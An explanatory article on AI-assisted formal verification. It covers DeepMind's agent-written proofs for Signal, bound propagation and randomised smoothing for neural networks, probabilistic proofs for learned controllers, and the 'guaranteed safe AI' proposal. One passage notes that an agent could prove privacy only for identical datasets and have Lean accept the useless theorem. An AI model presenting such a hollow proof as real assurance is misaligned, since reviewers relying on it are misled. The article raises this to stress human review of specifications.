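AI systems have recently made proofs about software much easier to produce. The most prominent example is AlphaProof Code, a set of AI agents that Google DeepMind announced in November 2026. The agents had spent four weeks verifying the core of the Signal protocol for encrypted messaging. They worked on libsignal, the protocol's reference implementation, compiled for a common type of Arm processor. According to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), researchers and AI models translated Signal's security goals into formal statements, human experts reviewed each statement, and agents then wrote the proofs.

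According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, about 1.2 million lines of Lean cover the reasoning about the protocol, and a further 5.3 million show that the machine code implements it correctly. The AI agents marked about 1% of this code for people to check. To test the method, the team put two old bugs back into the program, and the agents proved that both versions were insecure.

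DeepMind's proof about Signal is more limited than the complete formal proof Tom's Hardware describes. The team assumed that some cryptographic functions were secure, and the proofs cover conversations between two people but not group chats, according to Clubic's *Et si l'IA pouvait prouver qu'un logiciel est sécurisé ?*. Libnanews' *Signal* reports that the proofs rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of how the machine works. A mistake in those lines could make the proofs worthless. Xataka's *Verificar el código de Signal era un reto que llevaba años* reports that DeepMind had earlier verification of parts of Signal to build on, and that it has not disclosed what the project cost.

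Other projects give a better idea of the savings:

- *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) describes agents that wrote 125,000 lines of proof for cryptographic code in Rust. The estimated cost is a few dollars per line of Rust, though it varies a great deal.
- In *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026), an AI system verified a library that Signal uses, in a matter of hours. The library's own developers had needed three people and five months. The AI system did, however, start with precise statements of what each function should do and a set of trusted facts.
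- Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean, reports 27 working days for an AI-assisted proof about the programming language Move. The estimate without AI was five to six months.

None of these projects verified a learning algorithm. Most of their proofs concern code whose result is either right or wrong, whereas a privacy proof compares probability distributions. But agents wrote most of these proofs in Lean, and SampCert provides a definition of privacy and composition theorems in that language. If the cost per line were similar, a verified sampler and privacy accountant of 1,000 lines might cost a few thousand dollars, much less than training a large model.

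The proofs can be very long. *SafeJIT* (2026) describes a verified program that translates code while it runs, with about 75 lines of Lean for each line of C. Lean checks these lines, so nobody needs to read them all, but people do need to read the statement they prove. For example, an agent could prove that a program is private for every pair of *identical* datasets, and Lean would accept the proof even though the theorem is useless.

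Swarat Chaudhuri, one of the DeepMind researchers, compared having AI write both the goals and the proofs to taking an exam one wrote oneself. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) concludes that people should now concentrate on specifications. For a privacy proof, this means checking the definition of a neighbouring dataset, the values of ε and δ, and whether the theorem describes the code that will run.

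### Bounding the outputs of a trained network

Proofs about a trained network begin after training, when its weights are fixed. An input photograph can change in too many ways to test each one, so verifiers calculate limits on the network's output that hold for all of them.

The simplest method replaces each number by an interval. Take a tiny network with one input x, two hidden values and one score:

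a = max(0, 2x − 0.5)
b = max(0, x + 0.1)
score = a − b + 0.3

The network answers "yes" if the score is positive. At x = 0.5 the score is 0.2, and we want to know whether the answer can change when x moves by up to 0.1. If x lies between 0.4 and 0.6, then a lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and b between 0.5 and 0.7. From these intervals alone, we can conclude only that the score lies between −0.1 and 0.5, so the answer might change.

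It can't, because both hidden values stay positive, so the score equals x − 0.3, which lies between 0.1 and 0.3. The interval method did not show this because it treated a and b as if they varied independently. Fuzz overestimates in the same way when it derives 4 for the sensitivity of 3x − x. Bound propagation reduces this overestimation by bounding each value with linear formulas in the input, so that related changes can cancel out.

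Verification is harder when a hidden value may be either zero or positive. Suppose z lies between −1 and 2. The graph of max(0, z) bends at zero, so no single linear formula can describe it. A verifier can enclose the graph between two straight lines, for instance 0 below and 2(z + 1)/3 above. If these bounds are too loose, it checks the cases z < 0 and z ≥ 0 separately. With 40 such hidden values there could be 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, cases. Good verifiers usually need far fewer, but in 2017 Katz and colleagues showed that the exact problem is NP-complete for networks of this type, so no known method is fast on all of them.

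Developers compare their verifiers in an annual competition called VNN-COMP. The tool α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with case splitting, achieved the highest score each year from 2021 to 2025. The networks vary greatly in size. The ACAS Xu networks for aircraft collision avoidance have 300 hidden units each, while the image classifier VGG-16 has about 138 million weights. The number of weights is a poor guide to difficulty, because a verifier may be able to handle a large network if the allowed changes to its input are tiny. Modern language models are much larger still, and it is less clear which changes to a prompt the proof should cover.

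Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein found that rounding errors in a verifier's own arithmetic can invalidate its guarantees. They constructed inputs within the supposedly safe range that changed a classifier's output.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing, the successor to PixelDP, creates a new classifier that adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every pixel value, runs the original network on many noisy copies and returns the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that if the network gives the right label with probability at least p, where p is above one half, no change shorter than

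R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the smoothed label. Length here means ordinary Euclidean length. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

The formula comes from finding the worst network consistent with p. If an attacker shifts the centre of the noise by a distance d, the damage is greatest when a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift separates the network's right answers from its wrong ones. The probability of the right label then falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which is still above one half if d is less than R.

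The program has to estimate p by sampling. Suppose σ = 0.5, pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the network labels 9,000 of 10,000 noisy copies correctly. With 99.9% confidence, p is at least about 0.89. Since Φ⁻¹(0.89) is about 1.23, the radius is 0.5 · 1.23 ≈ 0.61.

A standard colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. If an attacker changes all of them equally, a total length of 0.61 allows a change of only about 0.0016 to each, less than half of one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. The radius does cover much larger changes to a few pixels, such as a change of 0.6 to a single number.

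Smoothing works with very large networks because it only has to run them. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues guaranteed the right label within a radius of 0.5 for 49% of test images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Carlini and colleagues raised this to 71% in 2023 by using an existing image generator to remove the noise from each copy before classifying it. The main drawback is the amount of computation, since a single guarantee may take 100,000 runs of the network. More runs allow a larger radius. Even if the network labels every copy correctly, the radius at 99.9% confidence is at most about 2.5σ with 1,000 copies and 3.8σ with 100,000.

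### Controllers in a random environment

When a network steers a vehicle or robot, its outputs affect its later inputs, and the environment adds randomness. A stable output for one input is therefore not enough to ensure safety. Probabilistic verification of a learned controller aims to bound the probability that the whole system ever reaches a dangerous state.

One method looks for a function V that measures danger and tends to fall over time. Imagine a drone that is x metres to one side of its landing pad. Each second, the controller halves the distance and the wind adds a random push with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1 metres. Let V = x². After one second, the average value of V is

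0.25x² + 0.01.

As long as the drone is more than 0.2 metres from the centre of the pad, this is at least 0.02 below the current value of V. If the drone starts within 1 metre of the centre, V is at most 1. For it to drift 5 metres away, V would have to reach 25. A quantity that is never negative and falls on average has at most a 1 in 25 chance of rising from 1 to 25, so the drone has at least a 96% chance of getting within 0.2 metres of the centre before that happens. The same calculation shows that it needs at most 50 seconds on average.

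Finding V by hand is rarely possible when the controller is a neural network. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023) train a second network to serve as V. A verifier then divides the possible states into small cells and checks that V falls on average from every state in each cell outside the target. Dividing each variable's range into 100 intervals gives 10,000 cells for a system with two variables, but 10²⁴ for one with twelve, such as a system described by position, speed and rotation in three dimensions. Most published examples therefore have few variables.

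The proof also depends on the description of the environment. The calculation for the drone holds for any wind distribution with the stated mean and standard deviation. But if the standard deviation were 0.2 metres, the average value of V would rise near the edge of the target instead of falling, and the proof would fail.

### Private but fragile, robust but leaky

A privacy guarantee for the training algorithm and a robustness guarantee for the trained model are independent, as two simple loan-approval programs show.

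The first program ignores its training data and always returns the rule "approve if the applicant's income is an even number", so it is differentially private with ε = 0. But the model is fragile, since an applicant who earns 60,000 would lose the loan by earning one unit more. DP-SGD can also produce a fragile model, because clipping and noise limit how much one training record can change the weights, but not how quickly the model's output changes with its input.

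Suppose a program calculates that the median income of 1,001 people in its training data is 41,237, and approves a loan for everyone who earns more. A verifier can immediately prove that an applicant with an income of 60,000 would still be approved if their income changed by less than 18,763. But the median of 1,001 incomes is one person's exact income, so anyone who can read the model learns what somebody in the data earns.

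A developer who needs both guarantees has to obtain them separately. Training with DP-SGD and then applying randomised smoothing works, because the smoothing is post-processing. But the developer should measure robustness on public images, since publishing results for the private training images would use that data again.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend such proofs from single properties to the overall safety of AI systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, proposes combining three components. A world model describes how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification in that world model. The proof may bound the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out. The drone example has simple versions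 of all three components: a formula for the drone's movement, a limit of 5 metres, and a proof that uses V.

In the same year, the British research agency ARIA set up Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme directed by Dalrymple, to develop this approach.

Critics mainly doubt that anyone can build a good enough world model. Andrew Dickson argued in his 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs give strong guarantees about symbols and programs but not about the physical world. Nobody can measure the state of a human body or a city in enough detail to prove what an action will do to it. A specification also has to define harm, which is at least as difficult for physical actions as for text output.

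Supporters reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. The proof for the drone, for example, only has to assume a limit on the wind's average strength, not predict the wind. This is a good answer for a machine with a narrow task in a well-understood setting, but much less convincing for a general assistant that talks to millions of people, because a model that allowed for everything they might do would probably make a useful proof impossible.

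By late 2026, the verifier was the part of the proposal with the strongest evidence. The Signal project showed that AI agents can write millions of lines of proof in weeks. Signal Shot, a separate effort to verify Signal, involves the Beneficial AI Foundation of Max Tegmark, one of Dalrymple's co-authors. But both projects deal with code, and in DeepMind's case the closest thing to a world model was a description of a processor, whose behaviour its designers had already specified. No such specification exists for a hospital or an economy, and writing proofs faster does little to produce one.
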